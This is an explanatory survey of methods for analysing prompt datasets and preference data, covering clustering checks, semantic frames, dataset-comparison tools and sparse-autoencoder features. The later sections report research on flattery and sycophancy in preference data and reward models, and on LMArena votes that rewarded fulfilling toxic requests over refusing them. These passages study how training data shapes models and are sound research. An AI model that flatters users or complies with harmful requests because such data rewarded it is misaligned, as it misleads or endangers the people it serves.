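Before changing the embedding model, the analyst makes the map about ten times with different seeds and calculates the adjusted Rand index (ARI) for each pair of runs. These scores give a baseline for judging the ARI between maps made with different embedding models. The average ARI can hide an unstable cluster, so it also helps to find each cluster's closest match in the other runs. If a cooking cluster of 600 prompts shares 540 with a cluster of 640, their overlap is 540 / 700 = 0.77, and the cluster is fairly stable. An unstable cluster has no close match because its prompts are scattered across several clusters in the other runs.

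The adjusted Rand index (ARI) can be misleading when the analyst changes the number of clusters. If each of 15 equal clusters split exactly in half, the ARI would be only about 0.65, even though nothing had gone wrong. The analyst should look at which clusters the prompts moved to. It is harmless for a cooking cluster to split into baking and soups, but if cooking prompts join chemistry in one run and travel in the next, they probably never formed a distinct group.

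**Reading random prompts** from a cluster tests its label better than reading Bunka's list of typical prompts, which is useful mainly as an introduction. If 20 random prompts all fit the label, the share of the cluster that does not fit is probably below 14 per cent, because a larger share would produce such a sample less than 5 per cent of the time. A cluster is suspect when its typical prompts look uniform but its random ones do not. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) reports a check of this kind, in which people judged the themes that a language model had assigned to 500 random posts from the social network Bluesky and found that about 90 per cent fitted.

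One way to test a cluster's label is to show it to a reader who knows nothing else about the cluster and ask which texts belong there. The texts should include 50 members that were not used to write the label and 50 prompts from the nearest cluster. If the reader accepts 48 of the members and 40 of the neighbours, the label is too vague, and if the reader accepts 15 members and no neighbours, it is too narrow. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) reports an easier test, in which people matched a cluster to one of four labels. The three wrong labels came from random clusters, so even a vague label could pass. A second language model can also take the reader's place. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) uses one model to name clusters and another to work out which texts belong to each name, and chooses the number of clusters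 partly by how well this works.

The analyst can test whether a map would reveal a group of prompts by planting a known one, for example by adding 50 prompts about tenancy law to prompt-collective and remaking the map. With 15 clusters, the average cluster has 622 prompts, so k-means will probably merge the new prompts with another subject under a label that doesn't mention law. They may still form a visible group on the map. If they scatter or are hard to distinguish from the dots around them, the map could have missed a real group of that size. Repeating the test with 100 and 200 prompts shows roughly how large a group must be before it appears. The analyst can also plant a style, for example by rewriting 200 prompts on many subjects as formal letters. If these stay spread across the map, the map cannot rule out other patterns of style.

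The analyst can also destroy any real clusters by shuffling each of the 1,024 numbers separately among the prompts, then map the result. If the new map's islands are as sharp as the original's, the sharpness of the original islands is not evidence of distinct subjects.

De Dampierre and colleagues treat it as meaningful that their map places web development close to business and far from mathematics. They could test this by calculating the average cosine similarity between the clusters in the full embedding, before projection. If web development is just as close to mathematics as to business there, the projection created the difference on the map.

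### Whether maps improve decisions

A map can pass all these checks and still not help anyone choose training data. *t-viSNE* (2020) reports promising results from a user study of a tool for inspecting t-SNE maps, but the study did not test decisions about training data. The GPT4All team used a map to clean its data but did not compare it with another way of finding the same faults. No published study seems to make this comparison for prompt datasets. Researchers could plant known faults in a dataset, give some people a map and others a search box and a random sample, and count how many faults each group finds in an hour.

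## Measuring chosen attributes and comparing datasets

A map places prompts near each other when their embeddings are similar, which usually means they share a subject. An analyst with a narrower question, such as whether the prompts concern work or leisure, can measure that attribute directly. One method that needs little computation is to place each text on an axis between two opposite statements.

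### Semantic frames

De Dampierre and colleagues call such an axis a semantic frame. To build one, the analyst embeds two opposed sentences, such as "this is about the future" and "this is about the past", and subtracts the second embedding from the first. A document's score is the cosine of the angle between its own embedding and this difference:

score = e_doc · (e₁ − e₂) / (‖e_doc‖ ‖e₁ − e₂‖)

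The subtraction removes what the two sentences have in common. This matters because one shared component dominates the embeddings of most single words, according to *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026). Subtracting the embedding of a word's opposite cancels that component.

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, and that the future sentence is at (0.6, 0.8) and the past sentence at (−0.6, 0.8). The difference is (1.2, 0), which points along the horizontal axis. For a text whose embedding has length 1, the score is therefore just the first number. Here are four invented prompts:

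| Prompt | Embedding | Cosine with "future" | Cosine with "past" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will cities look like in 2100? | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Did people in 1900 predict the future well? | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Convert five miles to kilometres | (0, −1) | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Sort this list by surname | (0.1, −0.995) | −0.74 | −0.86 | 0.1 |

The question about 1900 and the unit conversion both score zero, although the question is close to both sentences and the conversion is close to neither. The request to sort a list is also far from both sentences, but it is slightly closer to the future one, so a rule that counts every positive score as "future" would include it.

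Bunka's frames build on *FrameAxis* (Kwak, An and colleagues, 2020), a method for studying how news and reviews present a subject. *FrameAxis* scores every word in a text along an axis, then calculates bias, which is the average score, and intensity, which is the average squared distance between the words' scores and the average for the whole collection. If the collection's average is zero, a text with half its words at 0.4 and half at −0.4 has a bias of 0 and an intensity of 0.16, while a text whose words all score zero has 0 for both. Intensity thus separates texts that use both ends of the axis from texts that use neither. Bunka embeds each document as a whole and has no equivalent of intensity.

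### What the frames showed about prompt-collective

De Dampierre and colleagues scored every prompt in prompt-collective on two frames, future–past and work–leisure, and counted the positive and negative scores. They report that 85.8 per cent of the prompts were about the future and 76.8 per cent about work. They give the share for leisure as 13.2 per cent, which conflicts with their other figures. They also report that 69.2 per cent of prompts fell under both work and future and 6.6 per cent under both leisure and past, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

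| | Future | Past | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 69.2% | 7.6% | 76.8% |
| Leisure | 16.6% | 6.6% | 23.2% |
| Total | 85.8% | 14.2% | 100% |

The share for leisure should therefore be 23.2 per cent, and 13.2 is probably a misprint.

The team concluded that work and future are more closely related than leisure and past, because 69.2 per cent of prompts fall under the first pair and 6.6 per cent under the second. But most of that gap exists because work and future are both common. If the two frames were unrelated, 65.9 per cent of prompts would fall under work and future and 3.3 per cent under leisure and past. Both actual shares are 3.3 points higher.

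Even this small association may come from the frames themselves. Bunka draws them at right angles, but their directions in the embedding may overlap. If they do, a high score on one tends to come with a high score on the other. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) checks for this by calculating the cosine between each pair of its 28 axes, which include kind–cruel and foolish–wise. The same check would be quick to run on Bunka's two frames.

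Because scores near zero mean little, De Dampierre and colleagues drew a circle around the centre of the plot and discarded the prompts inside it. To choose its size, they had a language model, Mistral-7B, classify the prompts and looked for the radius at which its classifications best matched the scores. Agreement improved as the circle grew, but became erratic once very few prompts remained. In one case only seven were left, so two disagreements lowered the agreement to about 70 per cent. They settled on a radius of 0.25.

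The circle would remove the unit conversion, but a prompt with a strong score for work and almost none for time lies well outside the circle, so Bunka still assigns it to the future or the past. A separate cut-off for each frame would avoid this problem.

The check against Mistral-7B is also weaker than it looks. The team used the same comparison to choose the radius and to show that the method works, which favours the method. Mistral could answer "None" on either frame, whereas a frame assigns a side to every prompt outside the circle. Nobody compared either method with human readers. The frames are much faster, taking a few seconds for 10,000 texts where Mistral took 15 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. For a dataset of this size, though, being able to answer "None" is worth the extra time.

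### Whether a score measures the data or the embedding model

A frame score depends on a text's topic as well as the opinion it expresses. Kwak and colleagues found that in the word embeddings they used, "food" had a cosine similarity of 0.43 with "savory" and 0.16 with "unsavory". Mentioning food would therefore shift restaurant reviews towards "savory", even if every review were negative. They removed the word before scoring the reviews.

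Prompt datasets have the same problem. De Dampierre and colleagues also report that prompt-collective leans towards men over women and towards business over politics. Many of the prompts may be about men, or the embedding model may place programming and management nearer to "men", in which case a dataset that never mentioned either sex would get a similar score. The team says further research is needed to separate these explanations. Until then, the result on men and women should not count as a finding about the dataset.

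The choice of poles introduces more error. Opposites are hard to tell apart by similarity alone, because people use them in the same contexts. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that three language models represented words as nearly as close to their antonyms as to their synonyms, although a simple classifier could still pick out the antonyms from the models' internal states. If the same is true of sentence embeddings, the difference between two poles is small, and a good part of it can come from incidental wording. An axis can also point in roughly the right direction but measure something else. *TOPol* (2025) compares 543 axes with a known one, and similarity in direction explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in an independent measure of the same attribute.

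Longer lists of examples better define the poles of an axis. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) describes an axis that runs from the average of many negative sentences to the average of many positive ones, on the assumption that averaging cancels out everything unrelated to sentiment.

Text length also affects how well frame scores agree with other measures. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) used an existing dataset in which 145 people had described their mood, and compared the frame scores of their answers with their scores on a standard depression questionnaire. When people picked words from a list, the correlation reached 0.87. For paragraph-length answers, it fell to 0.13 when the poles were single words and 0.59 when they were statements from the questionnaire. Scoring each sentence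 separately and averaging the results raised the 0.59 to 0.79. An analyst with long prompts should probably do the same. Bunka's scores also agreed best with Mistral's answers for prompts of about 10 to 30 tokens.

These results came from people writing about their mood, which is what the axis measured. Most prompts in a general collection are not about time, so whether they count as "future" or "past" depends on where the zero point is. Kwak and colleagues avoid relying on the zero point by drawing 1,000 random samples from a background collection and reporting a lean only if it is unusual compared with those samples. An analyst could likewise score a second prompt dataset on the future–past frame. If 84 per cent of its prompts also came out as "future", the 85.8 per cent for prompt-collective would probably reflect the frame, or the fact that prompts generally ask for something that has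 not happened yet.

### Tools for counting attributes

Frames require the analyst to choose an attribute in advance. AutoHistograms, a Google tool described in *Automatic Histograms* (Reif, Qian and colleagues, 2024), instead proposes attributes that suit the dataset. It collects the 2,000 most frequent nouns and numbers, embeds them and groups them at several levels of similarity, so "email" can belong to both communications and computing. A language model names each group or rejects it as too mixed. The tool then draws a bar chart of how many records mention each word in a group, and clicking a bar shows those records.

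Users can also request a new chart. If someone types "sexually transmitted diseases", a language model lists examples, the software looks for similar words in the dataset, and the user confirms which words to count.

Ten people who work with text data at a large technology company each spent 20 minutes using the tool to explore a dataset of chatbot answers to medical questions. All ten worked out what the dataset contained without being told. Six remarked on the chart of diseases, where "cancer" appeared 144 times, 130 more than the next most frequent word. Participants also found possibly unsafe advice, including an answer that began "I'm not a doctor" and recommended lemon and tea. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that people can use the tool, but not that they would have missed these things without it. The charts count mentions, so an answer ruling out cancer adds to the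 same bar as one diagnosing it. When the tool first builds the charts, only the 2,000 most frequent words can get their own bars.

Detecting repeated phrasing requires a different tool. Developers often have a language model write training examples by giving it a few to imitate, and the results may cover many subjects while repeating the same sentence pattern. LinguisticLens, introduced in *Visualizing Linguistic Diversity of Text Datasets Synthesized by Large Language Models* (Reif, Kahng and Petridis, 2023), groups texts by their words, parts of speech or grammatical structure. It measures how similar two texts are by counting the short sequences they share and dividing by the length of the longer text. "Music that sounds like nature" and "films that feel like dreams" share only two of their five words, but their parts of speech are identical, so grouping by parts of speech puts them together.

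Reif and colleagues tried LinguisticLens on two sets of 500 examples, each set generated from five to ten handwritten examples. In a set of conversational remarks, they found clusters of near-copies beginning "what is your favorite" or "I love to". In a set of music requests, they worried that a model would learn the pattern of things "that sound like" other things. They also found a cluster of requests for the best music of particular decades, but here the user wanted more such requests, to cover the missing decades. A program that removed all near-duplicates would have discarded these requests. The tool's main limit is that its display suits texts of fewer than ten tokens, and most prompts and nearly all answers are longer.

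Texture, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, lets users choose which attributes to examine (Epperson, Mathur and colleagues, 2025). Users supply the texts and any mixture of single values (such as a date or topic), lists (such as authors), marked passages (such as words or phrases) and embeddings. Texture draws a linked chart for each attribute, so selecting a year in one chart updates all the others and the list of texts below. For example, a developer could select the shortest answers and see which sources they came from.

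The user study is the most realistic of the three evaluations. Ten people brought datasets they had already analysed, explored them for an hour with their usual methods, and returned for a second session with Texture. In the first session, eight looked at a few examples, often just the first rows. After the second session, the participants gave Texture 4.4 out of 5 for making the text easier to understand and 4.6 for helping them learn something new.

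Two of their discoveries are more informative than the ratings. One participant found that copies of a single Reddit post made up almost a third of a sample of 15,000. Another, preparing data to fine-tune a model, found that about 30 per cent of the prompts were near-duplicates with the same opening. Both had missed the problem in the first session and later noticed it from outlying clusters on Texture's map.

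This study comes closer than most to showing that a map improves decisions about data, but several things changed at once. Everyone used Texture second, after already spending an hour with the same data, and Epperson and colleagues prepared the tables and supplied embeddings for anyone who had none. Counting exact copies would also have exposed the Reddit post within seconds, but the participant had never done it, which is a good argument for tools that show such counts automatically.

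### Describing how two datasets differ

Comparing datasets avoids some problems with absolute scores, because an error that affects both datasets equally cancels out. The simplest comparison is to have a language model read both and describe the difference, but its answer may rest on a few odd examples. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates guessing what the differences are from checking those guesses.

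To generate each hypothesis, they showed GPT-3 five texts from each dataset and asked it to complete a sentence about how the two groups differed. They repeated this with different texts until they had 60 hypotheses, such as "is more positive". For each hypothesis, a second model then took 400 random pairs, one text from each dataset, and judged which text fitted the hypothesis better. A hypothesis separates the datasets perfectly if the text from the expected dataset fits better in every pair, and describes no difference if that happens in only half of them.

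The test used 54 pairs of datasets that people had already described. A smaller version of GPT-3, used alone, came close to the human description in its first five attempts for only 7 per cent of the pairs. Training it for the task and adding the checker raised this to 61 per cent, and using the largest GPT-3 instead raised it to 76 per cent.

Researchers had overlooked some of these differences. Many had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether a model can recognise subjective writing, unaware that it contrasts film reviews with plot summaries. A model could score well on it by learning to recognise reviews. The method also showed that in a dataset of text messages, those with links tended to be labelled "spam", and models trained on it treated every link as spam.

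Two datasets usually differ in many ways, most of them of no interest. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They measure a hypothesis h by its validity:

V(h) = (average truth of h in dataset A) − (average truth of h in dataset B)

If 30 per cent of the patients taking drug A mention paranoia and 12 per cent of those taking drug B do, V is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. With 60 hypotheses per comparison and the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about three would pass by chance even if the datasets did not really differ. The team set the threshold at 0.001, which reduces the expected number of false positives to 0.06. They also kept half of each dataset hidden from the software so that people could test its conclusions on texts it had not seen.

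One test of whether stating a goal helps used generated pairs of datasets with a known difference and a more obvious distraction. For example, one dataset might be entirely in English and mostly about sport, and the other entirely in French and mostly about art. A system given the goal of finding differences in topic answered correctly 12 per cent more often than one without that goal.

People can draw the wrong conclusion about causes from a real difference between datasets. Zhong and colleagues warn that their system finds correlations, not causes. If patients who take drug A report more anxiety than other patients, they may have been more anxious to begin with. Likewise, if one fine-tuning set contains more apologies than another, the models trained on them may still apologise equally often.

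### Comparing datasets with sparse autoencoders

A language model that compares texts by reading them has to reread them for every new comparison. Jiang and colleagues avoid most of this work with SAE embeddings, which record which of the SAE's named features are active in each text. To compare any two datasets, the method calculates the share of texts in each that have a given feature and subtracts one share from the other. A language model then rewrites the names of the 200 features that differ most and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses about how the datasets differ.

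Jiang and colleagues compared SAE embeddings with two methods in which a language model did all the reading. Comparing three recent models' answers with those of nine others took 3.5 million tokens with SAE embeddings and 25 to 28 million with the other methods. For single comparisons, SAE embeddings used about half as many tokens as the other methods. Jiang and colleagues describe SAE embeddings as two to eight times cheaper, but they counted tokens, and token prices vary between models. Ordinary embeddings are cheaper than either approach.

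Neither method gave consistently better results. In the tests with known film genres and tones, a language model asked to name the main difference scored 0.90 for genres, compared with 0.75 for the SAE, and 0.78 for tones, compared with 0.80. The SAE did better when comparing many datasets at once. For example, it showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models.

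SAE embeddings are most useful for finding things that nobody has thought to look for. Jiang and colleagues searched for pairs of features that often occur together but have unrelated names, which excludes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". To test this, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations. A language model reading the same texts found them in some runs but not others, depending only on the order of the texts.

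SAE features also help to distinguish texts by style, which ordinary embeddings tend to represent less clearly than subject matter. When the team clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, ordinary embeddings grouped them by content, such as money or time. When the team kept only the features related to reasoning, one group of solutions proceeded by "first" and "then", another argued with "so" and "since", and a third went straight to the calculation. Search results differed in a similar way. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned a text that kept repeating a French phrase.

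The list of features limits what an analyst can find. Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, removed many features related to harmful content, so this version is poorly suited to finding such content in a training set. The SAE also worked best on chatbot conversations, which resemble its training data. The software the team used accepts at most 2,048 tokens per text.

In a sample of 10,000 of Tülu 3's fine-tuning records, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answers. When they read the records, they traced this pattern to a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct". The language model they used for comparison had not found this connection. They narrowed the possible triggers to five features by comparing prompts whose answers contained the phrase with prompts whose answers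 did not.

They then gave Tülu 3 new prompts that varied these features. It produced the sentence when a problem had several parts and involved a character, sometimes even when the problem was about coding. Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same Llama model never produced it. Tülu's developers had included the sentence in their formatting instructions to the model that wrote the fine-tuning answers. This is good evidence that the behavior came from the fine-tuning data, although the researchers did not train a version of Tülu 3 without those answers to confirm it.

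## Finding out what a preference dataset rewards

Jiang and colleagues could trace Tülu 3's stock phrase by finding the fine-tuning answers that contained it, because fine-tuning trains a model to imitate each answer. In preference training, the model learns from the contrast between two responses to the same prompt. A phrase that occurs in thousands of chosen responses can therefore teach the model very little if it occurs just as often in the rejected ones.

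### Why the pair is the unit

Many methods of preference training rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the probability of response A beating response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If headings are worth two points and both responses in a pair have them, the points cancel, so the pair provides no evidence about what headings are worth.

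Here are 1,000 invented pairs, sorted by which responses contain a bulleted list:

| | Rejected response has a list | Rejected response has none |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response has a list | 500 | 100 |
| Chosen response has none | 200 | 200 |

Lists appear in 60 per cent of the chosen responses and 70 per cent of the rejected ones. Only the 300 pairs in which just one response has a list are informative, and the response with the list was rejected in 200 of them. Training on these pairs would tend to make lists rarer, though an analyst who read only the chosen responses might forecast more lists.

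### Prompts, responses and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, divide the making of a preference dataset into three steps. Someone writes a prompt p, usually one or more models write the responses A and B, and a judge adds a label y for the winner:

Pr(p, A, B, y) = Pr(p) × Pr(A, B | p) × Pr(y | A, B, p)

The second factor limits what the third can record. If both responses to every cooking question use metric units, the labels cannot show whether people prefer metric units, no matter how many people judge the responses. Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preferences" for the ways paired responses differ, and "expressed preferences" for the features of responses that predict the label.

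An analyst can study measurable preferences before anyone labels a pair, which is useful because collecting labels is expensive. Expressed preferences also depend on who did the labelling and under what conditions. For example, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that sustained strain on annotators may change which responses they reward.

### Length, lists and flattery

Most earlier studies of expressed preferences chose a feature in advance and checked whether it correlated with a response being preferred. For example, Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024 that length was correlated with the labels in preference datasets.

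*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in 2,500 pairs of responses from the Skywork collection, which developers use to train reward models. Reward models score responses in place of human judges during training. People chose the response with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when the other had none, and the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent.

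A response with more jargon may also be more accurate or more complete, so these figures do not show that people like jargon. To isolate each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses into pairs of versions that differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, they asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs and compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on Skywork.

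The reward models and people mostly agreed about lists, but they disagreed on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, because the models favoured both far more than people did. Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 when people judged and +0.36 when the reward models did. The models had apparently turned a slight imbalance in the training pairs into a much stronger bias.

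To test a remedy, the team added pairs in which the rejected response was a rewritten version with more of the unwanted feature, then trained the reward models further. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent overall. On flattery it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent, because the models had already favoured flattery less than people did and the new pairs made them favour it even less.

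The evidence that preference data reward flattery is weaker than commonly thought. Sharma and colleagues labelled responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements that Anthropic released in 2022, and found that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) repeats the test on three datasets with a grader that also considers whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing was appropriate, as it would be if a user said that the Earth orbits the Sun.

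*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that most of the evidence linking preference data to flattery is observational and does not separate the possible causes. A small preference for flattery could still have a large effect. According to a formal result by Shapira and colleagues, summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the effect initially depends on whether agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than the other responses the starting model writes. An analyst therefore can't forecast the effect from the dataset alone.

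The forecast gets harder when developers train in rounds and the model writes new pairs for each round. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to infer which features of style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness decided each comparison. With existing training methods, the mix of features moved further from that of the original human pairs with every round. A description of those pairs therefore becomes a poorer guide to what the model is learning.

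### Asking a language model for the rules

An analyst who tests only for length and flattery will miss preferences that nobody suspected. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose the features. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges responses by a written list of principles, the constitution. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for up to n principles that let a language model reproduce as many of those judgements as possible.

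A language model reads labeled pairs one at a time and suggests principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software embeds the suggestions, groups them with k-means and keeps one at random from each cluster. A language model then uses each remaining principle to judge the pairs, voting for the first response, the second or neither. The software discards principles that apply to less than a tenth of the pairs or that lead to more incorrect votes than correct ones, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

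To test a constitution, researchers check whether a model that follows it can predict labels it has not seen. Findeis and colleagues took 648 pairs from AlpacaEval, a dataset of human judgements, and reversed every label so that the correct answers went against a language model's usual preferences. They derived the principles from half of the pairs and tested them on the other half. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 34 per cent of the time without a constitution and 61 per cent with one.

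So the principles can override a model's habits, but they do not recover everything in the labels. A model that reversed its usual choices would have agreed with the labels about 66 per cent of the time. Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a lossy summary and say that other principles could fit the same labels. A principle that predicts people's choices may therefore not be the reason for them.

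### From pairs to features

Movva and colleagues also look for features without naming them in advance, but they begin with the measurable preferences and ignore the labels at first. They embed both responses and subtract one embedding from the other:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B

As in a semantic frame, the subtraction cancels much of what the two responses share, which here includes most of their subject matter. The remainder represents how they differ.

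They then train a separate sparse autoencoder on these differences for each dataset. Each autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active for an average pair. Jiang and colleagues used tens of thousands of features, but two responses to one prompt differ in far fewer ways than texts in general. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of that feature. For an emoji feature, a positive value means that A has more emojis, a negative value means that B does, and zero means that the feature does not distinguish the two.

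Using 32 features is a compromise. Using 128 did not improve predictions of the labels and produced more near-duplicates. But on Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about people's values, it raised the number of distinct, describable features from 24 to 72. An analyst who wants a full list of the ways the responses differ would do better with 128.

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and ask what distinguishes the responses. They repeat this with different pairs until they have five descriptions. Another model then reads 300 further pairs without seeing the feature's values and judges which response in each pair better fits each description. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's values. They keep the description with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that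 correlation could be due to chance.

On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When the team replaced the SAE with principal component analysis, only 4.9 did. A feature can pass even if its description is inaccurate, because with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The average fidelity was only 0.33. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a description as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values.

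The labels come in only at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers the regression estimates. Including ℓ prevents a feature such as "gives detailed examples" from getting credit merely because detailed responses are longer. If β is 0.5, raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by e^0.5, or about 1.65. For readability, the team converts the results into a change in win rate, which compares pairs where A has more of the feature with pairs where B has more, at the same difference in length.

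### How much the features account for

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and report how well it predicts the labels in five of them: LMArena, PRISM, Reddit, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. The LMArena data are votes by the site's visitors. For PRISM, annotators discussed contentious subjects with 21 models. The Reddit data use upvotes to decide which of two comments won.

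The measure is the AUC, the probability that a predictor gives A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The reward models in the comparison take the full text as input, and their scores give a rough estimate of how predictable the labels are.

| Dataset | Reward model | SAE features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
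|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% |

That is a lot for about four active features per pair. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier workshop version of the work, also found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of what embeddings could predict.

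The average obscures a failure on HH-RLHF, where most of the loss occurs before the SAE is applied. A regression on the full embeddings reached only 0.647, so the embeddings lack much of the information that the reward model uses. Adding terms that combine the prompt with the response raised this to 0.674. This suggests that what people reward in HH-RLHF depends partly on the request, which a list of response features cannot represent.

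Some Community Alignment annotators also wrote down why they preferred a response, and these explanations can be compared with the features because the method had not used them. In 5,000 pairs, a language model found that 60.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random inactive ones. The judge ignored direction, so praise for a response's list counted as a match with the feature "does not use lists". The result shows that the features often concern things people say they care about, but it does not test whether the regression gets the direction of their preferences right.

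Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team also rated 47 features that predicted the labels. By majority, they found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful.

Movva and colleagues compared their ten strongest SAE features per dataset with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Across the datasets, 43 of their 50 features predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. Their features also tended to be more specific, and none of the principles for LMArena captured its users' preference for headings and lists. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, eight principles remained predictive when both sets were included in the same regression, compared with four SAE features. The methods seem to complement each other, so it makes sense to use both when time allows.

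Neither method is a good way to study data where one answer is correct. Movva and colleagues removed questions about mathematics and code because an embedding is unlikely to show whether a solution works. But *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) annotates and compares five open preference datasets, including one about code.

### Datasets that reward opposite things

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations guided by their values, but the two datasets can measure quite different preferences. In PRISM, paired responses often differ in whether the model engages with a subject such as abortion at all. In Community Alignment, they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or mention social justice. This is probably because PRISM's responses come from many models, whereas Community Alignment's come from a single model, which the developers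 asked to write four answers with "diverse values".

The labels differ even more. To compare them, Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same set of features. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature tested. Reddit users preferred a critical stance, but the annotators for Community Alignment did not.

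Annotators within one dataset disagree too. In Community Alignment, annotators usually prefer lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent prefer paragraphs. Adjusting only this feature for each annotator slightly improved predictions of that person's other choices. A developer could personalise formatting this way without personalising political preferences.

Developers often mix several preference datasets when they train a model. Movva and colleagues warn that opposite preferences in these datasets may cancel out or affect the model unpredictably. They did not test this by training a model on a mixture, so they describe a conflict in the data without establishing how it affects a model.

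### Refusals on LMArena

The strongest expressed preference on LMArena was against refusals. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and avoiding sexual content lowered it by 14. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs where the refusal feature was most active, they found that one model had usually declined a toxic request and the other had fulfilled it. People nearly always chose the response that fulfilled the request. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points.

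To test whether these labels affect what a model learns, the team trained a reward model on the LMArena data. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs with the most extreme values of the feature, and trained again. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent. Scores for other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

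This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, because the team changed the suspected data and retrained the model. Guessing would score 25 per cent, and the original model scored below that, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. Adding noise to the labels would only have moved its accuracy towards 25 per cent, but the swaps raised it well above that. Still, the team tested a reward model, and a chatbot trained with it might change less or in other ways. The retrained reward model also got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

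Swapping a label assumes that the voter chose badly, but whether they did sometimes depends on the developer's policy. In one example from Movva and colleagues, the prompt requests a mock interview with a plane crash survivor who has apparently eaten her companions. One model wrote the interview, the other declined, and the voter chose the interview. A developer of a tool for novelists might well agree with the voter.

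The same votes determine LMArena's chatbot rankings. Swapping the 1,000 labels moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on its rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Why people rejected sustainability

In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Indifference to the environment seems an unlikely explanation, because 75 per cent of the annotators described their politics as left-leaning or centrist, and the response pairs suggest a different one.

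One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The chosen response suggested a black tuxedo, and the rejected one told the user to put sustainability first and rent or buy second-hand. A beginner wanted help building a website. The chosen response began with the site's purpose and audience, while the rejected one began with the environmental impact of having a website.

The users had not asked about the environment, so the rejected responses were less helpful regardless of anyone's views on environmentalism. The model had been instructed to write answers with diverse values, and it seems to have included sustainability in one of them whether or not it was relevant. The feature is therefore correlated with not answering the question, and a regression that controls only for length can't separate the two. Politics may still matter somewhat, because the size of the effect varied with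 annotators' political views.

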